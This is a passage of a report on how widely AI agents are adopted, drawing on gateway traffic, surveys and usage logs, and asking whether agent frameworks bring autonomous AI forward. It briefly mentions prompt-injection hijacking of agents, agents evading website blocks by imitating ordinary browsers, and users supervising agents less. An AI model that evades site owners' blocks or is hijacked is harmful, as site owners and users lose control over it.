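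Coding agents were the largest use of the gateway. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of their tokens in July, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. In Begeek's *Anthropic garde la main sur l’argent de l’IA*, Jesse Zhang, who runs the AI company Decagon, attributes this to companies using the best closed models to work out whether a new use is possible, then moving it to cheaper open models once it is routine.

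Open models have also begun to take some of the more expensive work. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and by the end of the month it was the eighth most used model on the gateway. Requests to K3 were about twelve times as long as those to Kimi K2.5, as one would expect of a model doing agent work. K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 accounted for nearly all of the rise in open models' share of spending that month. Anthropic still had 64% of the gateway's spending in August, but its share had fallen to about 32% by Vercel's November report, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*.

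The November report also shows that these customers adopt new models within weeks. More than half of their language model requests went to models less than two months old. Within a month of a model's peak, three in four of the teams that had used it had moved to another. They can switch this quickly partly because changing models on the gateway takes one line of code.

### Whom the routers leave out

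People who use a router have chosen a service designed for switching between models, so they are more likely than others to try a cheap new model. Most model use happens elsewhere. OpenRouter was handling more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to *State of AI*, a study of its traffic by the venture capital firm a16z. OpenAI's developer interface averaged about 8.6 trillion a day that October.

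Router figures also leave out people who use agents through a subscription, such as a Dot in ChatGPT, or through a free product like Muse. These are the agents that most people without programming skills would use, and nearly all of them run on closed models. The investor Tunguz, who follows the open models on OpenRouter, notes that these models still account for only a fraction of all model use.

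The data also leave out large companies that run open models on their own servers. Vercel's open share covers four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, and only the models they serve themselves. It therefore measures demand for cheap hosted models and is a poor guide to how many organisations run an open model independently of its maker.

Even on the gateway, a small number of heavy users can account for much of the change, so individual companies may be moving more slowly than the totals suggest. In June, when open models processed 29% of the tokens, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used any open model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). AT&T, which processes 45 billion tokens a day, uses open models for about 40% of its AI work and aims to reach 70% within a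 year, according to Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull’AI open-weight*, which cites the Financial Times.

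## How many firms and people use agents, and what holds the rest back?

Surveys and product logs cover many users that code repositories and model routers miss, but they count different things. Some count anyone who has tried an agent, even once to compare flights. Others count firms that run agents in production, for example to sort customer requests every day. Others count unsupervised use, such as a programmer letting an agent work for an hour without approving any step. By mid-2026 most large firms had tried agents and a large minority used them regularly, but long unsupervised runs were still rare.

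### Trials and regular use in firms

The consultancy McKinsey surveys firms about agents every year. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations in May and June 2026. Respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. They reported how far their organisations had got with agents, defined as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

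| Agent use | Over $1 billion revenue, 2025 | Over $1 billion revenue, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| Scaling in at least one business function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |

Almost all the growth came from large firms that moved past the trial phase. The share of large firms with no agents fell by only three percentage points, and agent use at smaller firms barely changed in a year when free software for AI agents became widely known.

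A firm that reports "scaling" agents in one function may still make limited use of them. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. Each answer is one employee's view of their own organisation, and people who respond to a consultancy's AI survey probably work for firms more interested in AI than average.

Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. The question covered all kinds of AI, so the figure doesn't show how much agents contributed. By comparison, 80% of individuals reported that AI had made them more productive.

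Records of actual use also show larger firms ahead. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts with company financial data up to March 2026. Among listed American companies, adopters tended to be larger and more valuable, and to spend more on research. Most of that use was probably ordinary chat rather than agents.

### Open models in production

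Developers who build AI into their own applications drop open models more often than closed ones before the product goes live. In the survey that SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026, half of the 1,494 developers used both kinds. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 60% of those using open models had reached a pilot, compared with 65% for closed models. The gap grew from five points at the pilot stage to 12 in production, where the figures were 51% and 63%. These figures cover chatbots and other features as well as agents, because the questions were about models in general.

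Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rises with company size, from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000, while the rate for open models stays between 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better with open models too, and it attributes the problem to the tools for hosting and updating open models. Large companies may also prefer a supplier that takes responsibility when something fails, which better tools would not change.

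### How many people use agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to compare chatbot and agent use directly. Of everyone who used Codex or ChatGPT in the 28 days before 11 June 2026, it calculates the share who used Codex. It treats OpenAI's own staff as a separate group because they have unlimited use of Codex, training, and managers who want them to use it.

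| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of all text the models produced | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used Codex, but they accounted for a sixth of the text. The number of weekly users had grown more than fivefold since January, with the fastest growth among non-developers.

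Codex users are only some of OpenAI's agent users. ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code, and about 22% of its turns involved at least one outside tool. The count also predates ChatGPT Work and the Dots, which are aimed at people who don't write software. Johnston and colleagues were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and outsiders cannot check the logs.

Perplexity's records show what people outside programming do with an agent. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, 2025) analyzed hundreds of millions of interactions with the agent in the Comet browser from July to October 2025. They counted anyone who made at least one request as an adopter, so adoption here only means trying the agent. They classified 55% of requests as personal, 30% as professional and 16% as educational. The most common task, at 9%, was help with course exercises.

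People who got the Comet browser on its first day were 4.3% of its users but made 18.9% of the requests to its agent. On average, each made nine times as many requests as someone who joined when the browser opened to everyone. These early users had paid $200 a month or come off a waiting list, so they were keener than most to begin with. The number of people who have tried an agent is therefore a poor measure of how much work agents do.

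Research on how people use agents also relies mostly on American platforms and offers little evidence about Chinese ones, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026).

### How much people let agents do alone

The best evidence on supervision comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's API. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

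Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop checking each action and instead watch the run, stepping in when it goes wrong. This is plausible because someone who approves every edit has little reason to interrupt. But people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the difference may partly reflect who stayed rather than growing trust.

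The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes in early January 2026, compared with more than 25 minutes three months earlier. Because this increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

The overhang is easy to exaggerate. METR's estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, is far above 45 minutes, but it measures how long tasks take humans. An agent may do several hours of human work in a 45-minute run.

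Outside Claude Code, 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, probably because they don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether someone checked the result later.

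Users have been asking agents to do longer tasks since then. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. The share of personal users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These estimates cover all requests, whether or not Codex completed them. Anthropic's figures also predate Auto mode becoming Claude Code's default, so many people probably now supervise less without having decided to.

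### More code, but few more releases

Even heavy use of agents may change little outside the team that uses them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work remotely, made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install). Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines written by 741% but releases by only 20%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the remote agents because those agents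 cannot release software themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with bottlenecks. At each stage, a person has to do something with what the previous stage produced, such as review a change or test a program. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally, the output Y of a stage that combines AI's work X with human effort H is:

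Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X and H are both 1, Y is also 1. If X rises to 2.8, the equivalent of 180% more commits, and H stays the same, Y rises by about 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but Y has a similar limit with any weights as long as people still do part of the work.

The extra software does not have many users either. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and a little in Google's Play Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the three stores.

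However, these data leave out programs that companies write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. That work would not appear as a public release or an app, so the 30% figure may understate what agents have added.

### Reliability

Anthropic found that 32% of the times people interrupted Claude Code, they were supplying missing technical information or a correction, and 17% of the time Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Unreliable agents are still worth using if a person can catch the mistakes, but that person's time limits how many agents they can run. Most Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once.

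Time spent checking an agent's work can cancel the productivity gain. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which experienced developers were 19% less productive with agentic coding tools, but also cite other studies that found gains of 35% to 40%.

In Mozilla's survey of developers who were adding AI to their applications, only 17% chose poor model performance as an obstacle to using open models. The survey would not have included people who had given up on AI altogether.

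### Security

In the same table, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, the most common answer after computing costs. The share ranged from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia.

Security is a more serious worry with an agent than with a chatbot because an agent needs access to be useful. A personal assistant that can read its owner's email, files and open browser sessions can do more for them, but anyone who takes control of it through prompt injection gets the same access. Firms that buy a closed model usually get a security audit, terms for handling medical records and an option to have no data kept. Mozilla lists these among the advantages closed suppliers still have. A firm that runs an open model itself keeps its data in-house but has to satisfy its auditors without that help, which may be one reason large companies favour closed models in production.

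### Integration and maintenance

Agents also need access to the systems where the work happens. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for a missing password, token or permission. In Mozilla's table, 18% of the developers had trouble fitting open models into existing systems. Better models do little to solve this problem, because someone with authority has to grant the access.

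Johnston and colleagues found that use of the same agent varied widely between groups who all had access to it. Among business users, lawyers produced on average 1.9% of their AI text with Codex, and engineers 26.8%. The researchers argue that if only capability mattered, use would be similar wherever the model was available. They point instead to access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and whether anyone is available to review the results. Part of the gap between lawyers and engineers surely exists because Codex began as a coding tool.

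Maintenance is an ongoing cost once an agent works. Mozilla's figures are 24% for upkeep and updates and 23% for deployment, hosting or scaling. The owner of a closed service does this work for its customers, while users of open software must do it themselves or pay a host.

### Countries and websites that shut agents out

Some people cannot get an agent because of where they live. As of early December, Anthropic and Meta still offered their persistent assistants in only a few countries.

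Comet gives an idea of how much such limits matter. About 60% of the people who tried its agent during a 15-week study first did so in the final three weeks, after Perplexity opened the browser to everyone on 2 October 2025. Removing the waiting list and the price of $20 or more a month evidently led many curious people to try the agent, although these latecomers used it much less.

Income seems to matter too. Across 100 countries, the number of people per million who tried the agent had a correlation of 0.85 with national income on logarithmic scales. Regional rules can also favour open models. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict the processing of critical data abroad, and a local firm can comply by running an open model on its own machines.

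Website owners can block an agent even where people are allowed to use it. Engadget reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. A more capable model would not help, because the owner decides which agents to allow.

The effect of a website blocking agents depends on whether they can use another site instead. Yang and colleagues found that five websites accounted for 43% of all requests to Comet's agent. LinkedIn alone received 93% of the requests about professional networking, so a block by LinkedIn would end almost all of that use. For buying services, the top five sites received only 35% of requests, and an agent blocked by one could try another. Some agents may get past a block because their traffic looks like an ordinary browser's, but a large company's product can hardly rely on that.

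### Do institutions set the pace?

Most of these obstacles are decisions for people and organisations to make, and many economists think such decisions determine how fast any technology spreads. Johnston and colleagues cite the economic historian Paul David's study of electricity in factories. At first, many owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came decades later, when factories put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the floor around the work.

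McKinsey's results fit this account. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported the largest profits from AI said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Successful firms may have more money to spend on redesign, so this doesn't prove that redesign causes the profit. Firms also overestimated how fast they would change. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the survey, concludes that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

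Unlike electric motors, agents can do some of their own installation. Setting up, configuring and maintaining software are among the most common jobs people give Codex. A factory owner had to rebuild the plant to try a new way of working, whereas a worker can try one with an agent in an afternoon and abandon it the next day. Johnston and colleagues think agents may spread faster than earlier technologies did because experimenting with them is easier.

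OpenAI itself is their best example. In January 2026 its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI text, and a month later about 75%. But OpenAI wanted the change and paid for it, running training sessions during those months and putting no limit on use. The example shows how fast agents can spread once an organisation has decided to use them, but it is much weaker evidence of how long other organisations will take to decide.

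An agent that can install software cannot approve its own access to a payroll system, accept liability for a mistake or make Amazon grant it access. The reply is therefore most convincing for people who can make those decisions alone, such as a freelance programmer or the owner of a small shop. In McKinsey's survey, the share of smaller firms scaling agents rose only from 21% to 22%, though by this reasoning they should have gained the most from cheap, self-installing software. The survey closed in June, before Muse and Dots offered agents that need no installation, so the 2027 figure for smaller firms will be a fairer test.

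## Do agent frameworks bring autonomous AI forward in time?

The argument that agent frameworks bring autonomous AI forward is that language models can do more than a chat window allows, and that tools, memory and a loop let them use this extra ability to finish work. Developers can write the software in days and anyone can copy it, so autonomous agents reach the public well before they otherwise would. On this view, the agents then earn money, produce training data and help build the next model, which also arrives earlier as a result.

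### From "wrappers" to "unhobbling"

The idea spread within weeks of AutoGPT's release. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that programs like AutoGPT would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of GPT-4. It argued that the loop supplies parts of human thinking that a bare model lacks, such as setting subtasks, checking progress and remembering earlier steps. The post described the existing programs as limited and error-prone, but argued that improvements would probably come easily because BabyAGI, a similar project, had taken about three days to build, with code written by GPT-4. It predicted an internet full of working agents within a year.

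In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi warned, "Woe to those who don't extrapolate here." He argued that once an agent could reliably finish larger subtasks, a user could string those together into even larger ones, and that plenty of tinkering remained to be done. His argument depends on agents reaching that level of reliability.

In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about threefold a year, together multiplying the effective compute behind a model by about ten every year. He also argued that "unhobbling", or removing simple obstacles that keep models from using everything they learned in training, would turn chatbots into agents. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most complex mental work as well as people, was "strikingly plausible"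 by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

A framework can provide only part of what Aschenbrenner meant by "unhobbling." His fixes included tools and scaffolding, which outsiders can write, but also training on human feedback, which changes the model itself, and step-by-step reasoning, which worked well only after companies had trained models to do it. A framework supplies only the software, so evidence that unhobbling works is weak evidence that frameworks do.

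The argument also combines the claim that frameworks let people use existing abilities sooner with the claim that they cause new abilities to exist sooner, and the two need different evidence.

### A model for the date of access

A person can use an agent for a given job once three conditions hold. They can obtain a good enough model, somebody has written a good enough harness, and they can afford to run it. The last condition to be met sets the date:

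access = the latest of (model, harness, cost)

wide use = access + adoption lag

Suppose a good enough model becomes available in month 4, a good enough harness in month 6, and cost is no obstacle. People get access in month 6. If a ready-made framework lets someone finish the harness in month 1, five months sooner, people get access only two months sooner, in month 4, because they still have to wait for the model.

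| Case | Model | Harness | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready framework | Month 4 | Month 6 | No obstacle | Month 6 |
| Ready framework | Month 4 | Month 1 | No obstacle | Month 4 |
| Ready framework, but running costs stay too high until month 9 | Month 4 | Month 1 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Ready framework, but no adequate model until month 12 | Month 12 | Month 1 | No obstacle | Month 12 |

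In the last two cases the framework saves no time, because access would have come on the same date even if the harness had been finished in month 6.

People who pay for a closed model can use it on release day, while people who need open weights must wait for an equally capable open model, which most 2026 estimates say takes two to seven months. Harness developers can practise on the closed model in the meantime, so a harness is usually ready when the open model arrives. Frameworks therefore seldom determine when people who run their own models get autonomous AI.

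Frameworks might have a larger effect by shortening the lag between access and wide use. If wide use comes a year after access, the framework in the example moves it from month 18 to month 16. If the same framework also made agents easier to install and maintain, cutting the lag from twelve months to eight, wide use would come in month 12. Mozilla concluded that open models reach production less often because of poor tooling, which suggests that better tools could shorten the lag. But in McKinsey's survey, smaller firms barely increased their use of agents in a year, which suggests that free software had not shortened it by mid-2026.

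The formula treats the model and the harness as independent, but a better harness can make a weaker model good enough and so bring the model's date forward too. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the add-on techniques they reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner's growth rates imply, a fivefold gain would bring that date forward by roughly eight months.

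Eight months is a generous figure for a harness, since some of those techniques retrain the model, and swapping one competent harness for another barely changes results on coding tasks. The figure is more believable for a small model with little room in its prompt. Even then, the gain happens only once, so every later level of ability would also come eight months early but progress would be no faster. A lasting speed-up would need another gain of that size every year.

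### AutoGPT waited for a better model

AutoGPT's harness existed in March 2023, and users soon found its limits. One commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* spent a few days with AutoGPT and BabyAGI and reported that both went off track even when writing a series of blog posts from a list. The commenter had underestimated how much their own constant corrections contributed in an ordinary chat. Another commenter thought the approach was failing but might conceivably work with GPT-5 or later.

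After OpenAI's o1 and similar reasoning models appeared, the post's author revisited the prediction and found that progress had been slower than expected. Step-by-step reasoning had not worked well until companies trained models specifically for it. Agents had also struggled to read web pages until models could see them as images, and developers had spent their time building workarounds by hand. Both problems were limitations of the models. The author added that companies had been more enthusiastic about better models than about better agents.

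Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for why so few of AutoGPT's early contributors stayed. The project came out before frameworks routinely included safeguards such as a way to end a loop, error handling and points where a person approves the next step. These safeguards would have saved users money, but they would not have helped the model finish jobs it could not do. Figures on returning contributors cannot separate the effects of missing safeguards from those of weak models. The stronger evidence that the models were the problem is that newer ones do much better in a loop as plain as AutoGPT's.

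The first model good enough for useful coding agents arrived in February 2025 at the earliest, when Anthropic released Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that even then, studies had not conclusively shown that AI sped engineers up. AutoGPT's harness therefore came about two years before a model that could make it useful for coding. If the harness had appeared a year later, useful coding agents would probably not have been delayed.

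### OpenClaw's models were probably waiting for it

With OpenClaw, the models seem to have come before the framework, since Steinberger built it on models that already powered other agents. Running OpenClaw on models from early 2025 would show how much earlier it could have worked.

How much time OpenClaw saved depends on which later product counts as equivalent. It saved almost no time for people who wanted help with files on a computer, because Claude Cowork came out only weeks later. People who wanted an assistant that works in a chat app and activates by itself would otherwise have waited roughly seven months for Muse.

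Only people who could install OpenClaw benefited from this saving. Demand for an easier version was clear almost immediately. Kris Marszalek, who had paid $70 million for the domain AI.com, promoted the site with a Super Bowl commercial in February and described it as an easy, secure version of OpenClaw. Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name there. People who cannot use a command line first got a harness with Muse, so OpenClaw helped them only if it led Meta to release Muse sooner.

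Cost can also be the last obstacle to wider availability. It was for Dots, which reached the $20 plan two months after launch, partly because they needed so much computing. More agent software would not have shortened that wait.

### Whether agents pay for better models

Agent frameworks can speed up the development of AI abilities themselves only if they change something that model builders use, such as their income, data, research or plans.

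The most obvious way agent frameworks could bring autonomous AI forward is by increasing AI companies' income. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing, which in turn produces more capable AI. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is about a year of progress at the current pace. A free harness adds to such revenue whenever its users pay for requests to a closed model.

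The effect on the date is small under reasonable assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to estimate that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the ECI. Suppose that sales through open frameworks let a laboratory train its next model with 10% more computing. It would gain:

6.5 × ln(1.1) ≈ 0.6 points

At 15 points a year, that is about two weeks of progress. Doubling the compute would equal about three and a half months of progress. The 10% figure is illustrative, since no laboratory reports how much of its income comes through other people's harnesses.

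Two further facts weaken this route. Investors still fund most of the laboratories' spending, so an extra customer matters mainly through its effect on investors' expectations. And developers who can switch models freely have been moving their routine work to cheap open models, so part of the money from open frameworks now goes to companies that are trying to catch up. This widens access by making open models good enough sooner.

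Cunningham and colleagues did not estimate whether the income loop could sustain itself. Their condition for that depends on five more quantities, including how much output rises with capability, and they have little or no direct evidence for several of these. They also expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly than research does.

### Whether agents supply training data

A record of an agent's run contains the request, each tool call, the errors and any correction from the user, so it is useful for training a better agent. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. They think companies may find it easier to keep increasing the data used after the main training run than to keep improving the filtering of raw text.

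There is demand for such records. In April 2026 Meta installed software on its American employees' computers that tracked mouse movements and other activity for AI training, and told them they could not opt out. It paused the programme in June while it investigated an exposure of sensitive data, according to The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026). Meta would have had little reason to provoke its staff if it already had plenty of suitable data.

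Open frameworks are a poor source of training data for model developers. If a user connects one to a hosted model, the provider receives the text of the run but may not know whether the result was any good. If the user runs the model on their own machine, the provider receives nothing. The owner of a closed product sees the whole session, including when the user interrupts. Widespread use of agents may well improve later models, but the benefit goes mostly to companies that own both the model and the harness.

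Nobody outside the labs can measure how much this data route matters, because companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks accounting for a data shortage would push his forecasts slightly later, at least if synthetic data proves a poor substitute. If he is right, records from real users are worth more than an estimate based on income alone would imply.

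### Whether agents speed up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues spend most of their paper on research, where the loop is shortest. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing, and the more capable model then helps researchers to find better algorithms. The authors ask when this would become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. In their model, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

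return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is estimated at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort to improve them have both grown about threefold a year. The last number is set at 6.5, the same as for computing, on the assumption that better algorithms and more computing have equivalent effects. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

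Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no gain, their productivity has risen by about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it relies on people's own impressions and because writing code is only part of research.

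The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is reasonable, but it depends on inputs that nobody knows well. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. However, the paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%. A fourfold gain would clear that threshold, but a twofold gain would not. The middle number is probably rising as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months.

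A feedback loop that cannot sustain itself still amplifies an outside improvement. Suppose a better harness made a laboratory's whole research effort 10% more productive. Its algorithms would eventually be about 10% more efficient, which would bring autonomous AI forward by two weeks, as 10% more computing would. The improved model would then add a smaller gain, and so on. With a gain of 9% a point, each round is about 0.56 times the size of the one before, so the rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original improvement. The total would be about five weeks instead of two, spread over several generations of models.

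That is the most a public framework could plausibly contribute by this route, and the real contribution is probably smaller because the laboratories write their own harnesses. An open harness affects their research only if their staff adopt it or borrow from it, or if outsiders use it to make discoveries that the laboratories then apply.

The loop may also be limited by computing power, because agents can write experiments faster than a fixed stock of chips can run them. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models. Agents may also improve mainly at work that a program can check, such as making code run faster. Algorithms could then advance quickly while models improved slowly at ordinary office work, and the agents that most people want would come no sooner.

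### Whether competition speeds things up

A successful agent can frighten other companies into spending more. Zuckerberg described this at an internal meeting on 2 July 2026, according to a recording Reuters heard. He said that in January and February his senior staff had worried that Meta would not adapt fast enough, and that executives were "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code. Meta laid off about a tenth of its workforce in May and moved some 7,000 people to teams working on AI.

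He said that the progress of agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" and that the bets behind the new structure had not yet paid off. The Straits Times reports that he expected larger benefits within three to six months.

This is one executive's explanation of an unpopular reorganisation, and it covers only four months. He said only that progress had not *accelerated*, so it may have been steady. Meta did get a product from the effort, since Muse came out two months later. Still, the episode is a fair test of the competition argument, because Meta had money, staff and a strong motive. It moved thousands of people within months in response to its rivals, but by the chief executive's account the agents did not improve any faster.

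The tool that had impressed his executives was also closed. If the press accounts are right, OpenClaw influenced Meta's choice of what sort of product to build, and copying a product idea gives people access to existing abilities in a new form.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined how other developers came to build models like OpenAI's GPT-3. The largest accelerating factor was publicity about what GPT-3 could do, followed by sponsorship of computing, then the release of open-source training tools. Lack of computing was the main obstacle. The open-source tools were for training models, not running agents, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a framework's demonstrations could matter more to rivals than its code, because they show what is worth building.

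### Models take over work that harnesses did

A harness technique gives agents an ability early, but the advantage lasts only until models no longer need the technique. The workarounds for reading web pages in 2023 and 2024 lost much of their value once models could view the page as an image. Retry prompts and reminders to plan have also been losing value, as newer models retry and plan more often without being told to.

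Some of the forecasters with the shortest timelines never expected much from wrappers. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls the early 2024 views of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, when the group began writing the scenario. Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at tasks that did not require long stretches of independent work, and that companies mainly needed to train them to work independently for longer. In the scenario, fast progress comes from training and automated research.

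Supporters of frameworks can reply that somebody had to discover that agents work better when they check their work or condense their notes before a company could train a model to do so, and that open projects let thousands of people look for such habits at once. This is plausible, and it would make frameworks a form of shared research. But measuring their contribution would require knowing which ideas the laboratories took from open projects and which they already had.

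### Many projects repeat the same work

Counting agent projects overstates how much they advance the field. In the access model, a harness becomes available when the first adequate one appears, so a tenth project finished in the same month doesn't bring that date forward. Later projects can still help by being cheaper or easier to use.

Zhang and colleagues' data show how separate these efforts are. Of about 12,600 people who contributed code to the 15 frameworks they studied, only 590 (under 5%) had contributed to projects from more than one organisation. On average, more than half of a project's early contributors never returned after their first contributions. Microsoft probably drew contributors away from Semantic Kernel when it replaced that framework and AutoGen with a third. The sample leaves out most projects that were abandoned early, so more effort is wasted than these figures suggest.

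Some of this work is not wasted, because projects share people and code. About 82.5% of the people who crossed between organisations had worked on LangChain, and other projects used its code. CrewAI was first built on LangChain's core, and Langflow's visual editor uses LangChain components directly. Sharing parts gets a new harness out sooner, but the harness helps only where nothing else was missing.

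### What forecasters leave out

The AI Futures Project's forecasts concern events inside one company. Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading laboratory would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

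That later update includes a simple calculation, based on how much AI speeds up a laboratory's programmers. Kokotajlo puts the present speed-up at 2 times, and expects the part above 1 to double every five months until the speed-up reaches 20 times. It has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives a date in spring 2028. A better harness could bring the date forward by raising the present speed-up. If the speed-up rose from 2 to 2.2 times and nothing else changed, the date would be about six weeks earlier. The gain would have to reach the leading company's programmers, so a framework that only outsiders used would not change the date.

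The AI Futures Project also extrapolates from revenue, but it uses revenue as a gauge of progress, and wider use of agents is not part of the forecast. The forecasters fit a curve to past capability and revenue, guess how much the leading company will be earning when it has an Automated Coder, and read the date off the curve. They list the share of computing that a company devotes to customers among the factors the curve leaves out.

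Their published dates are based on the assumption that progress is as fast as technically feasible, so they also leave out government intervention. The dates don't show when outsiders could use an Automated Coder. Someone who needed one with open weights would have to add the time before the company released it and then the capability lag, which was about seven months in the group's own comparison of Chinese and American models.

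When the group checked *AI 2027* against events, it judged that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The largest error was in the prediction furthest from laboratory work, which was how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The opinion survey used to measure this had shown no movement, though the forecasters suspect that they chose a poor measure.

In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 8%. The question was about how fast the technology improves, not how many people use it.

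Researchers who study diffusion start with how quickly a technology is adopted. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* predicted that adoption would be far slower than progress in the technology. He draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a general-purpose technology has its economic effect when many sectors adopt it, and that people misjudge the timing if they watch only the inventions. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolated from past technologies to estimate a median adoption time of about ten years for one introduced in 2022, with about five years of variation. It expects AI to spread faster than that.

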